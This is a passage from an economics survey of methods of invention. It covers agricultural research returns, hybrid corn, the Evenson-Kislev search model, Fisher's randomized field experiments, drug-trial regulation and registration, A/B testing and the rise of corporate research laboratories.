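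Most of the return came from spreading the centres across the country. If Embrapa had spent its whole budget in Rio de Janeiro, the main site of Brazilian farm research before the 1970s, the ratio in the model would have been under 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Spending it all at one of the other sites would have done almost as badly on average. The national figures depend on the model, so they are less certain than the evidence that places similar to a centre's location did better.

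In Brazil, Embrapa's research gave an advantage to farms with the right soil and climate, wherever they were, and economists still found this advantage after leaving out municipalities close to a centre. Kantor and Whalley's American study measured distance in miles, so it would have caught only part of such a gain.

### American farm productivity and research spending

*The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that total factor productivity on American farms grew by an average of 1.42 percent a year from 1910 to 2007. Total inputs grew little because decreases in some offset increases in others. Wang (2014), in *Cooperative Extension System*, reports that by 2011 farm output was about 2.5 times its 1948 level while inputs had grown by 4 percent, which implies productivity growth of about 1.4 percent a year.

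Pardey and Alston's *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* describes a rise and then a fall in the growth rate of farm productivity. The Breakthrough Institute's *Public Agricultural Research Is Drifting Away From Farm Productivity* (2026) links the slowdown to inflation-adjusted public spending on agricultural research, which has fallen by a third since its peak in the early 2000s. The state stations also devote about half of their research to farm production today, down from about two-thirds in the 1970s and 1980s, and do more on nutrition and the environment.

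Less money for research would slow growth even if the stations worked as well as ever. In the growth equation, that is a fall in research effort S with no change in the method term α. The institute, which argues for more spending, does not separate the effect of lower funding from other causes. Farm research takes years to affect growth, so cuts that began in the early 2000s can explain little of any slowdown before about 2010. Improvements may also have become harder to find, which would produce much the same fall in the growth rate.

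In April 2026 the White House proposed to end Hatch funding, then $265 million, according to CSA News' *President's budget request proposes research funding cuts* (2026). This was part of a $510 million cut, in the U.S. Government's budget for fiscal year 2027, to grants that states receive by formula. The White House called these grants "pre-determined earmarks for university pet projects" and proposed to award research money by competition instead. US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rules require states to match Hatch money dollar for dollar, so the loss could be larger if states withdrew their share as well. In June, however, the department opened applications for $125 million a year to modernise land-grant universities' research buildings, according to Martin's *USDA Launches 2026 Funding for Land-Grant Research Upgrades* (2026).

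House Republicans advanced a spending bill that would largely keep the Hatch Act funding. If Congress did end it, Brazil's experience suggests that farm productivity would change little for the first several years, and by then many of the plots and breeding programmes would be hard to restart.

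## Hybrid corn and plant breeding as a search

Much of the early work on hybrid corn took place at the American experiment stations. Hybrid corn became the first case in which an economist estimated the value of a method of invention. In the late 1950s Zvi Griliches traced how hybrid seed spread across the United States and then calculated the return on the research behind it.

### How breeders make a hybrid

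Until the 1930s nearly all American farmers grew open-pollinated corn, which the wind fertilizes at random, and saved part of the harvest as seed. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957) describes how hybridization replaces this random pollination with controlled crosses.

1. The breeder fertilises a plant with its own pollen, does the same to its offspring for four or more years, and throws out the poor lines along the way. The survivors are inbred lines, which are uniform but weak and low-yielding.
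2. The breeder crosses two unrelated inbred lines. The offspring regain their vigour, and a few of these crosses clearly outyield the original corn.
3. The breeder crosses two of these hybrids with each other to make seed for sale.

The third step took ten years to find. G. H. Shull proposed crossing inbred lines in 1908, but the seed had to grow on a weak inbred plant, so it was scarce, expensive and often the wrong size for planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones of the Connecticut station suggested the double cross, which allowed the seed to grow on a vigorous hybrid plant.

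Farmers who plant hybrids have to buy new seed every year, because plants grown from saved seed inherit a reshuffled mix of genes and lose much of the extra yield. This gave private companies a reason to pay for breeding, since farmers could not reproduce the seed themselves. In one district of Iowa's official yield test, the number of firms entering hybrids rose from 5 in 1935 to 50 in 1941.

### A separate breeding programme for each region

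A hybrid bred for Iowa may fail in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and diseases are different. Griliches described hybrid corn as a method of inventing because breeders had to use it again in each area before farmers there had a hybrid worth planting.

Griliches measured the delay by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land under hybrids in each of 31 states. He described each curve by when it began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. He dated the beginning to the year when hybrids reached 10 percent of their eventual share, which he took as a sign that good seed was on sale.

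| | Iowa | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrids reach 10 percent of their eventual share | about 1936 | about 1948 |
| Time to rise from 12 to 88 percent of that share | about 4 years | about 8 years |
| Eventual share of corn land | 100% | 80% |

Alabama farmers started growing hybrid corn 12 years after Iowa farmers, although the method had been public since 1918. Evenson and Kislev put the gap at 20 years, which does not match Griliches's dates. They add that farmers in West Africa waited 70 years longer than those in Iowa, and that farmers in Central Africa still had no hybrid corn in 2005.

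Southern farmers could hardly have adopted hybrid corn much earlier, because their experiment stations produced few important hybrids before the mid-1940s. Seed companies also went first to areas with a lot of corn land, where selling seed cost less. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) reports a rank correlation of 0.7 between the density of corn land in an area and the date seed companies entered it, or 0.9 without the Southeast. Hybrids spread faster from east to west than from north to south, because places at the same latitude have similar growing seasons and could often share a hybrid.

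### How one set of data gave both 700 percent and 40 percent

Griliches (1958), in *Research Costs and Social Returns*, compared the benefits of hybrid corn with everything that public and private breeders had spent on it. He estimated the benefits from field trials, in which hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than open-pollinated corn, and from the amount of land that farmers had switched to hybrids. Spending began early in the twentieth century, but the benefits arrived only after 1927.

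Griliches converted all the costs and benefits to a common date at a chosen rate of interest, so that sums from different years could be compared. At 10 percent, the benefits were worth about 70 times the costs. Since $70 invested at 10 percent pays $7 a year, each dollar of research cost had bought the equivalent of $7 a year forever. This is the famous return of 700 percent.

The internal rate of return, calculated from the same data, was 35 to 40 percent. The difference comes from how each measure values the early spending.

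| Interest rate | Value in 1933 of $1 spent in 1910 | Benefits divided by costs | Yearly return per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 | about 150 | $7.43 |
| 10% | $9 | about 70 | about $7 |
| 40% | $2,300 | about 1 | about $0.40 |

At 40 percent interest, the early spending compounds so much by the time farmers benefit that costs and benefits are about equal, so the internal rate of return is about 40 percent. Griliches disliked this measure because it "values a dollar spent in 1910 at $2,300 in 1933". He preferred to value the money at what it could have earned in some other public investment. *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D* (Rao, Hurley and Pardey, 2019) recounts the calculation but swaps the interest rates for the ratios of 70 and 150, although its own formula gives the pairing in the table.

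Whichever measure is used, the estimate depends on what corn yields would have been without hybrids. In *The political economy of hybrid corn* (1986), Jean-Pierre Berlan and Richard Lewontin point out that between 1937 and 1945, as hybrids spread quickly through the Corn Belt, corn yields grew by 2.8 percent a year while wheat yields grew by 4.4 percent. They add that machinery, fertiliser and crop rotation were changing too. Griliches's side-by-side trials avoid most of this problem, but they cannot show how well open-pollinated corn would have done with the same attention from breeders. That alternative was realistic, since international breeders later improved open-pollinated corn before they turned to hybrids.

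Griliches also assumed that hybrids had the same percentage advantage in every region and in all weather. Some historians have argued that hybrids spread because they survived the droughts of 1934 and 1936. According to Moser's (2021) *Introduction* to a volume on agricultural research, Meyers and Rhode found in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress* that hybrids coped better with heat in Iowa but not in other states. This finding largely supports Griliches's decision to leave drought out.

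Griliches himself raised the largest reservation. Hybrid corn was a known success when he chose to study it, and his calculation left out the costs of failed research elsewhere. *Contributions of Zvi Griliches* (Heckman 2006) reports that Griliches soon began to question using such cases to judge research programmes in general. In 1964 he published estimates for public agricultural research as a whole, based on differences between states.

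### What later surveys found

Estimates of the return to agricultural research seemed implausibly high even before Griliches. Early in the twentieth century, US Secretary of Agriculture James Wilson asked his staff how much the department's research had earned, and they reported nearly $1,000 a year for every dollar spent. Wilson told them to cut the figure to $500, the most he thought Congress or the public would believe. *A Meta-Analysis of Rates of Return to Agricultural R&D* (Alston, Chan-Kang and colleagues, 2000) retells the story before reviewing 292 studies that contain 1,886 estimates.

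Only 21 percent of the estimates fell between 40 and 60 percent a year, the range economists often cited as the normal return. Estimates for research alone ran from −7.4 percent to 5,645 percent, even after the removal of two extreme outliers. Across all the estimates the mean was 81 percent and the median 44 percent, so a minority of very large estimates pulled up the average. Estimated returns were lower for broad programmes than for narrow ones, as one would expect if researchers tend to choose successes for narrow studies.

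Alston and colleagues also found that statistical studies reported higher returns when they assumed a short lag between research and its effects. Research can take decades to reach farms and then stays useful for decades more, and many researchers underestimate these lags, according to *Research Lags Revisited*. A study that looks back only ten years credits recent spending with gains from older research and places the benefits too soon after the costs.

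Over 90 percent of the evaluations in a later version of this collection used the internal rate of return. The median of 2,627 reported rates was 37.5 percent a year. Rao and colleagues recalculated the results as benefit-cost ratios, the measure Griliches preferred. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a 30-year horizon, the median ratio was 5.4. Agricultural research still looks like a very good investment, but hybrid corn's ratio of about 70 was 13 times the median.

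Rao and colleagues also report a modified internal rate of return, which assumes that benefits earn an ordinary rate of interest once they arrive. It follows directly from the benefit-cost ratio:

modified rate = (1 + discount rate) × (benefit-cost ratio)^(1/years) − 1

For the median project, the modified rate is 1.10 × 5.4^(1/30) − 1, or 16.4 percent a year. It can be read like the interest rate on a savings account, but the ordinary internal rate usually cannot. A dollar earning 37.5 percent a year would grow to about $14,000 in 30 years, compared with about $95 at 16.4 percent.

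The choice of measure also changes which projects look best. Among 412 evaluations that reported both measures, switching from the internal rate to the benefit-cost ratio at a 10 percent discount rate commonly moved a project more than 100 places in the ranking. In a 2017 draft, Rao and colleagues found an average internal rate of 67 percent for research in the United States and 45 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. The modified rates were almost equal, at 17.5 and 17.0 percent.

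The modified rate has its own weakness, because it depends on the discount rate the analyst chooses. In the same draft, its average rose from about 14 percent at a 5 percent discount rate to about 25 percent at a 20 percent discount rate. An earlier recalculation by the same economists, which Moser cites, put the median below 10 percent.

### The search model

Switching to hybrids gave a farm a one-time increase of 15 to 20 percent in corn yield. Any further gain had to come from better hybrids. In 1976, Evenson and Kislev published a model of how quickly breeders can find them.

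In the model, a breeder's techniques and stock of genetic material determine a range of possible varieties, most of them mediocre and a few excellent. Each new line is a random draw from this range. The breeder tests *n* lines and keeps the best. If the values follow an exponential distribution, in which better varieties become steadily rarer, then on average:

value of the best line = floor + spread × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*)

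The floor is the lowest possible value, and the spread measures how widely the values vary. The sum adds up the gaps between the *n* lines when they are ranked from worst to best, starting from the floor. On average, the worst line is 1/*n* of a spread above the floor, the next is 1/(*n* − 1) of a spread above the worst, and so on up to the best, which is one full spread above the second best. Testing one more line adds only one small term, 1/(*n* + 1), to the sum.

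| Lines tested | Expected best line, exponential distribution (spreads above the floor) | Expected best line, bell curve (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 3.9 |

Each tenfold increase in testing adds about 2.3 spreads. A method that makes testing ten times cheaper, whether through faster field trials or an AI system that screens candidates, therefore adds that amount once, and the breeder needs another tenfold improvement to gain it again. Evenson and Kislev treat this rule as a reasonable approximation for other distributions, but it overstates the gains for a bell curve, where each tenfold increase adds less than the last.

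The model also gives a reason why ideas might get harder to find. If each draw measures the logarithm of productivity and breeders keep adding tests to the earlier ones, the search produces the growth equation, with β equal to 1 divided by the spread. If β is 3, the spread is one third, and making testing permanently ten times cheaper eventually raises productivity by a factor of about 2.15, the cube root of 10, without changing its long-run growth rate.

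Recharge moves the whole distribution of new lines upward, so that a typical new line is better than before. Evenson and Kislev list three ways in which plant breeders do this: collecting and evaluating unfamiliar seeds, combining traditional farmers' varieties into advanced lines that other breeders can use, and crossing crops with related species.

After a breeder has tested 1,000 lines, the next one has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the best so far. If new material shifts the distribution up by 2.3 spreads, the chance rises to about 1 in 100. Testing ten times as many lines a year would at first produce new records at the same rate as this shift. Repeating the gain through testing would require another tenfold increase, while repeating it through recharge would require another shift of the same size, which might be easy or impossible.

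### The Green Revolution as a test

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding crop varieties through developing countries from the mid-1960s. International research centres bred many of these varieties, and national programmes then adapted them to local conditions. The centres employed less than 5 percent of the scientists, but 36 percent of the new varieties came from crosses made at a centre, and another 20 percent came from national crosses that used a parent from a centre.

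Evenson and Kislev used this division of labour to test their model. For wheat, rice, maize, beans and potatoes, they related the number of varieties that each national programme released between 1965 and 1996 to its number of breeders, the stock of international varieties released in the country, and the programme's own earlier varieties. They controlled for differences in climate and period.

| 10 percent more of | Increase in new national varieties, all five crops |
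|---|---|
| National breeders | 4.5% |
| International varieties | 3.8% |
| Earlier national varieties | 1.4% |
| All three together | 9.7% |

Adding breeders alone brought diminishing returns, but programmes that also received new material could increase output almost in proportion to their inputs. The exception was wheat, where 10 percent more of all three inputs raised output by only 5 percent.

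The evidence for recharge is only suggestive. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the number of breeders, it assumes that each extra breeder adds less than the last and estimates only how much less. Evenson and Kislev also assume that the stock of international varieties does not depend on conditions in the national programme. A country with an active seed agency might release more varieties of both kinds, which would make international material look more useful than it was. The test also counts varieties without measuring how much better each one was.

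International centres could also have discouraged national breeding by offering finished varieties that competed with local ones. In countries with little land under a crop and low population density, this competition discouraged national breeding more than the centres' useful material encouraged it. Across developing countries as a whole, the encouragement was stronger, and Evenson and Kislev estimate that the doubling of spending on the centres between 1965 and 1985 led national programmes to invest 18 percent more.

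Their equation leaves out any diminishing returns to recharge. In the United States, where breeders have had access to much new genetic material, yields of major crops grew by 1.81 percent a year from 1936 to 1990 and by 1.17 percent a year from 1990 to 2009, according to Moser. Moser also cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in American agriculture fell by a factor of nearly four between 1970 and 2007. Recharge was therefore too weak to keep improvements from getting harder to find.

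Alston and colleagues nevertheless found no sign that rates of return to agricultural research had declined over time. The two findings are compatible because a 1 percent gain in yield is worth twice as much when the harvest is worth twice as much. Research can therefore remain a good investment even as each percentage point of growth requires increasing amounts of research.

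## Randomized experiments and statistics

The search model assumes that a breeder who has tested a thousand lines knows which one is best. In a real field this is hard, because soil, drainage and disease vary from plot to plot and often affect the harvest more than a new seed or fertiliser does. Rothamsted had 76 years of harvest records when it hired Ronald Fisher in 1919. Over the next decade Fisher worked out how to get reliable results despite the variation between plots.

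Suppose plots with identical treatment typically differ from the field's average by 10 percent (one standard deviation), and a new fertiliser raises yields by 5 percent. If an experimenter compares one treated plot with one untreated plot, the typical error in the difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 percent, so the fertiliser will seem to reduce yields more than a third of the time.

Fisher's remedies were replication, blocking and randomization. Replication means giving each treatment to several plots. With *n* plots per treatment, the typical error in this example falls to 10 × √(2/*n*) percent, which is 7 percent for 4 plots and 2.5 percent for 32. *Technique of Field Experiments*, a Rothamsted paper, gives replication the second purpose of showing how large the error is, since any difference between plots with the same treatment must come from something other than the treatment.

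Blocking, which the paper calls local control, means dividing the field into compact blocks and putting every treatment in each one. The experimenter compares plots only with their neighbours, so differences between one end of the field and the other don't affect the comparison. If differences between blocks account for half of the variance in yields, blocking improves accuracy as much as doubling the number of plots.

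Randomization means deciding by random draw which plot in a block gets which treatment. If an experimenter always puts the new fertiliser on the left and the left side is wetter, adding more plots won't remove the bias. A random draw is equally likely to favour either treatment, and it lets the experimenter calculate how often chance alone would produce a given result. For example, there are 70 ways to choose 4 plots out of 8, so if a fertiliser does nothing, the chance that the 4 treated plots turn out to be the 4 best is 1 in 70.

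*The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) was a first attempt to set out these principles. Fisher later recalled that experimenters had confused two aims, making a comparison precise and getting a valid estimate of its error. For example, a regular chessboard pattern of plots may give quite accurate comparisons, but there is no sound way to estimate how accurate they are. The designs spread quickly. *The Contributions of Rothamsted to the Development of the Science of Statistics* (Fisher, 1934) reported that new field experiments in most parts of the British Empire and many foreign countries followed them closely.

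### Testing several factors at once

John Smeaton tested waterwheels by varying one component at a time, and by the 1920s this was standard advice for field trials. Fisher thought the advice "wholly mistaken". He compared a good experiment to a carefully planned questionnaire and warned, in a passage reproduced by QuoteProject, that nature often refuses to answer a question asked on its own.

Suppose a station wants to test nitrogen, phosphate and potash, with four plots on each side of every comparison. Changing one factor at a time takes 16 plots: 4 with no fertiliser, 4 with nitrogen, 4 with phosphate and 4 with potash. A factorial design uses each combination of the three once, which takes 8 plots. The yields below are invented and leave out soil variation.

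| Fertilisers on the plot | Yield |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Nitrogen | 26 |
| Phosphate | 22 |
| Potash | 20 |
| Nitrogen and phosphate | 32 |
| Nitrogen and potash | 26 |
| Phosphate and potash | 22 |
| All three | 32 |

The four plots with nitrogen average 29 and the four without it average 21, so nitrogen adds 8 on average. The same eight plots show that phosphate adds 4 and potash adds nothing. Each plot counts in all three comparisons, so half as many plots are enough.

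If an experiment compares *r* plots with *r* others for each of *k* factors, changing one factor at a time takes (*k* + 1) × *r* plots and a factorial design takes 2*r*. The first method therefore needs (*k* + 1)/2 times as many plots, which is twice as many for three factors and three times as many for five. But the number of combinations doubles with each added factor, so testing every combination of ten factors would take at least 1,024 plots. Experimenters with many factors usually test only a chosen fraction of the combinations, which leaves them unable to separate some effects.

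The factorial design also reveals interactions. In the table, nitrogen adds 6 without phosphate and 10 with it. An experimenter who had tested each fertiliser alone would have expected a yield of 28 from nitrogen and phosphate together, but the true yield is 32. The estimate of an interaction is less precise than that of an average effect, because the gain from nitrogen without phosphate depends on only two plots with nitrogen and two without.

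In the growth equation, a better design raises α in field research once, by a multiple that depends on how many factors are tested. A breeder who only compares varieties is testing one factor, so the formula gives a multiple of 1, which means no gain. Blocking still helps that breeder. If it lets a station test twice as many lines on the same land, the search model implies that the best line improves by about 0.7 of a spread.

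### Medicine and the 1962 efficacy rule

A doctor who chooses which patients get a new drug may favour those most likely to recover. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin for tuberculosis that used random numbers to decide who got the drug. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest.

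American law did not yet require evidence of this kind. From 1938, companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In 1961, doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring "substantial evidence" of efficacy, according to an FDA history of drug testing. The agency also arranged a review of more than 3,400 drugs it had approved only for safety, according to its *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. Reviewers judged nearly 40 percent of them ineffective. The agency issued a final decision on one group of these drugs as recently as May 2026, and a few cases are still open.

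In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the losses caused by the rule. According to the summary of his work in *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), the rule cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, and American introductions fell by 54 percent relative to British ones. Peltzman concluded that the net loss to consumers was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases.

The estimate came from Peltzman's model of how demand had affected the number of new drugs between 1948 and 1962. He used it to predict how many would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that other things changed in the same years. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, safety tests had become more elaborate, and companies might already have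 found the drugs that were easiest to discover. The FDA's commissioner made the last argument in the 1970s, pointing out that the number of new drugs was also falling in England, France and Germany.

Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain as a comparison to separate these causes, since it did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. They counted the new drugs that each country's industry discovered per million dollars of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this rate fell from 0.232 to 0.039 in the United States, almost sixfold, and from 0.408 to 0.144 in Britain, almost threefold. If the American rate would otherwise have fallen as fast as the British one, regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Using fuller models, they estimated that regulation multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise.

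This is probably an underestimate, because Britain tightened its own safety rules in 1963 and British companies also had to meet American requirements to sell in the United States. But the comparison includes only two years of British data from before the law, and part of the cost came from delay at the FDA rather than from the trials. The average time to approve a new drug rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, though Grabowski and colleagues call the data crude. Mulligan cites later research finding that 1992 reforms to the FDA brought large benefits with little loss of safety.

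Whether the missing drugs mattered depends on how many of them worked. Peltzman looked at ratings by hospitals, state agencies and the American Medical Association and concluded that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. The FDA's review found a much higher share, but it covered thousands of products, many of them not new chemicals, so the two figures are not directly comparable. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that patients cannot judge a drug without good trials, and that without a regulator, companies that run cheap, poor trials would drive out those that run expensive, good ones. It also accepts that a regulator can set the standard too high. Peltzman's figures include the cost of the trials but little of the value of what doctors learned from them.

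### Why better testing can mean fewer discoveries

A randomized trial can still mislead if the researchers choose what to report after seeing the results. Suppose a drug has no effect on any of ten unrelated measures of health, and each has a 5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference by accident. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Researchers can prevent this by naming the primary outcome, the one that decides whether the treatment worked, in a public registry before they enrol any patients. A 1997 US law led to such a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov.

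Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. However, about half of the later trials had begun before 1997, so their registration came too late to be a full safeguard.

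Of the 25 registered trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of them might have looked successful.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the drop in positive results. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, from 60 percent before 2000 to 64 percent after. Companies contributed money or drugs to nearly all the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. The hardest alternative to rule out is that ordinary heart care had improved. When patients already routinely take several drugs that work, a new one can add less, so fewer benefits would be a real sign that ideas are getting harder to find. The institute also became more closely involved in designing its trials at about the same time. With 55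 trials and so many changes around a single year, Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

Positive results are also uncommon in other large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The 120 trials tended to give less favourable results than earlier, smaller trials.

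Stricter testing can reduce the number of apparent discoveries without losing any real ones. Suppose 20 of 200 treatments work, and loose and strict testing both detect 16 of them. If 30 percent of the useless treatments also appear to work under loose testing, compared with 5 percent under strict testing, then strict testing reduces the number of apparent discoveries from 70 to 25.

| | Loose testing | Strict testing |
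|---|---|---|
| Working treatments that pass | 16 | 16 |
| Useless treatments that pass | 54 | 9 |
| Apparent discoveries | 70 | 25 |
| Share that are real | 23% | 64% |

Research output measured by the number of positive trials would fall 64 percent, although patients had lost nothing and doctors had much better information. Any method that works by catching errors can therefore look like a setback when researchers measure its effect by counting papers, patents or new drugs.

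A disappointing result can also be valuable. The Women's Health Initiative, one of the trials in the sample, found that a common hormone treatment raised the risk of heart disease, and one economic model estimated a return of about $140 per dollar spent on the trial.

### The speed of the RECOVERY trial

Large trials often take years to recruit patients. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments began recruiting in 2020, nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol (Knowlson and Torgerson, 2020, *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*). Within 81 days it had enrolled 11,303 patients at 175 hospitals.

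The organisers kept the protocol simple and compared four drugs with a single group of patients who received usual care, whereas four separate trials would have needed four such groups. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that 2,104 patients received dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and 4,321 received usual care. This two-to-one split is about the most efficient when four drugs share a comparison group.

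Dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days from 41.4 to 29.1 percent among patients on ventilators, and from 26.2 to 22.0 percent among those on oxygen alone. The trial also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors in many countries were already giving to patients, did not help.

Knowlson and Torgerson applied these differences to the 6,980 people admitted to British hospitals in the month after the announcement, leaving out those who could not take the drug or did not need oxygen. They estimate that dexamethasone saved about 260 lives that month. The estimate assumes that every hospital started using the drug at once and that none would have used it widely without the trial.

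The trial enrolled only about 15 percent of hospital patients with Covid-19, and the share at individual hospitals ranged from 3 to 80 percent. Knowlson and Torgerson calculate that if half of eligible patients had joined, results would have been ready by 9 April instead of 16 June, saving another 2,880 lives by mid-July. That estimate is too optimistic because the trial measured deaths within 28 days and enrolled its first patient on 19 March, so no patient would have completed the follow-up by 9 April. Faster recruitment would still have helped.

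### Randomized tests in business

Companies with websites can run randomized experiments far more cheaply than farmers or doctors can. In an A/B test, software shows each visitor one of two versions of a page at random and compares what the two groups do. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, studied 35,918 technology start-ups from 2015 to 2018. They used one database to see when each firm installed A/B testing software and another to estimate its weekly page views. About 17 percent of the firms used the software at some point.

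Start-ups that used the tools had far more visitors, but most of the gap had other causes.

| What the comparison allows for | Extra page views with A/B testing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 280% |
| Lasting differences between firms | 46% |
| The number of other web tools in use as well | 11.8% |
| Each firm's own growth trend as well | 8.5% |

Page views had not been rising faster in the year before firms adopted the software, and the gain took about a year to appear. Adopters also launched 9 to 18 percent more products, judging by news headlines. They were slightly more likely to pass 100,000 page views in a week, and slightly more likely to have no visitors. Koning and colleagues interpret the increase in firms with no visitors as young firms abandoning bad ideas sooner.

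The software was not randomly assigned, so a firm may have adopted it around the time it hired better managers or found a promising product. The later journal version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, reports a gain of 30 to 100 percent after a year of use. The wide gap between the two versions' estimates suggests that the result depends heavily on the statistical model.

These results are weak evidence about the whole economy. Page views do not measure output, and a site may draw its extra visitors from other sites, so the gain could be much smaller if every firm ran such tests. Firms without the software also learn in other ways. Koning and colleagues cite a steel mill whose large productivity gains over 12 years came mostly from informal adjustments to the process.

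No study isolates the effect of statistics on national growth. Fisher's designs reached most of the British Empire within 15 years of his arrival at Rothamsted, leaving few places for comparison. They also spread in the same decades as tractors, artificial fertiliser and hybrid seed. Statistical methods also affect growth by improving other methods of invention. The high returns that economists report for agricultural research already include whatever better field trials contributed, and nobody has measured that contribution separately.

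## The corporate research laboratory, its rise and its decline

A company with a large market has more reason to pay for research than a single farmer does, because it can use one improvement in everything it sells. A corporate research laboratory is a part of a company where scientists and engineers work full time on discoveries and inventions, separate from daily production. Few American companies had one in 1900, but more than 2,000 did by 1940. Since about 1980, large companies have published less and less science, and universities and small firms have taken over much of the work.

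### What the laboratory added to the lone inventor

In the nineteenth century most American inventors worked for themselves and sold their patents to companies or investors. *Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024) describes a busy trade in patents, with its own lawyers, agents and journals. Companies bought inventions but saw little reason to employ inventors. In 1885 the head of the patent department at American Bell, the forerunner of the telephone company AT&T, wrote that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors".

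General Electric's work on the light bulb illustrates what a laboratory could do that a lone inventor usually could not. Early tungsten bulbs turned black inside as they aged, and the company had run out of remedies to try. Irving Langmuir, a chemist on its staff, studied the cause and found that tungsten was evaporating from the hot filament, so even a perfect vacuum would hardly have lengthened the bulb's life. He filled the bulb with an inert gas that scattered the evaporated particles, and General Electric had a better lamp by 1913.

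Langmuir had a salary from General Electric and could spend several years on a question that might have led nowhere. He needed a very high vacuum for the work and produced it by modifying a pump imported from Germany. The problem came from the company's products, and the answer led to more research on electronic tubes, which work on related principles. General Electric owned the resulting patents, so it could recover the cost. American law granted patents only to individuals, who could transfer them, and companies did not routinely require such transfers in employment contracts until well into the twentieth century.

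A corporate laboratory can raise S in the growth equation by adding researchers, or α by making each researcher more productive. It is a better method of invention only if it raises α, and most of the historical data don't separate the two effects.

### From Menlo Park to Bell Labs

Thomas Edison opened a laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876, where he and his assistants developed the phonograph and a practical light bulb. Hartog and colleagues class the laboratory as an extension of the inventor's workshop, because Edison controlled it personally and it was not a department of a manufacturing company. The corporate model came from Germany, where the dye makers BASF and Hoechst had research laboratories by the 1870s and 1880s. By 1891 Bayer had a central laboratory with modern instruments, a scientific library and staff with doctorates.

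General Electric founded its laboratory in 1900, with no direct connection to Edison's. AT&T turned to research because it could not make good use of inventions it had bought. In 1913 it acquired the rights to the Audion, a tube that could detect and amplify radio signals but worked erratically. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022) reports that the physicist H. D. Arnold and a team of 25 researchers needed two years to make it reliable. The improved tubes amplified calls on the first telephone line from New York to San Francisco in 1915. In 1925 AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, set up Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, as a separate research company. The chemical company Du Pont studied long-chain molecules to improve its paints, rubber and rayon, and the work led to nylon in the 1930s.

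The First World War sped up the rise of corporate laboratories. The British blockade cut American companies off from German dyes and chemicals, and many managers concluded that they needed laboratories of their own. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, began surveying these laboratories in 1920. It listed companies with permanent research staff and equipment, and left out those that only occasionally put together a team from their production workers.

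| Survey | Companies listed |
|---|---|
| 1927 | 999 |
| 1931 | 1,620 |
| 1933 | 1,562 |
| 1938 | 1,769 |
| 1940 | 2,264 |

The surveys were not a full census, so some of the increase may reflect better coverage. Staff numbers grew faster than the number of companies. Arora and colleagues report that laboratory employment rose almost fivefold between 1927 and 1940. Using the same surveys, the economist David Mowery counted about 2,800 scientists and engineers in manufacturers' laboratories in 1921 and about 28,000 in 1940.

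In 1938, just 45 companies employed half of all industrial research staff. AT&T spent $23.2 million on research and development in 1930, almost five times the combined spending of the universities of Chicago and California, the two universities that spent the most. AT&T's research budget fell by a third over the next five years, while Du Pont's rose from $5.5 million to $6.6 million.

### Why companies began to do science

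A company profits directly from testing materials and improving products, but it is harder to explain why it would invest in scientific knowledge, which rivals can use too. To find out why some companies did, Arora and colleagues studied 466 American companies that held patents between 1926 and 1940. They measured each company's science by its journal papers, its laboratory staff and the prominent scientists it employed.

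Arora and colleagues conclude that companies did scientific research because American universities could not. Inventions in chemicals and electronics had come to depend on science, but the leading research was European. No leading American university awarded more than two doctorates a year in electrical engineering until the 1930s, and many of the teachers had only a bachelor's degree. For each company, Arora and colleagues measured the gap between American and European science as the European share of publications in the fields its patents drew on. Companies with a gap one standard deviation larger published about twice as many papers.

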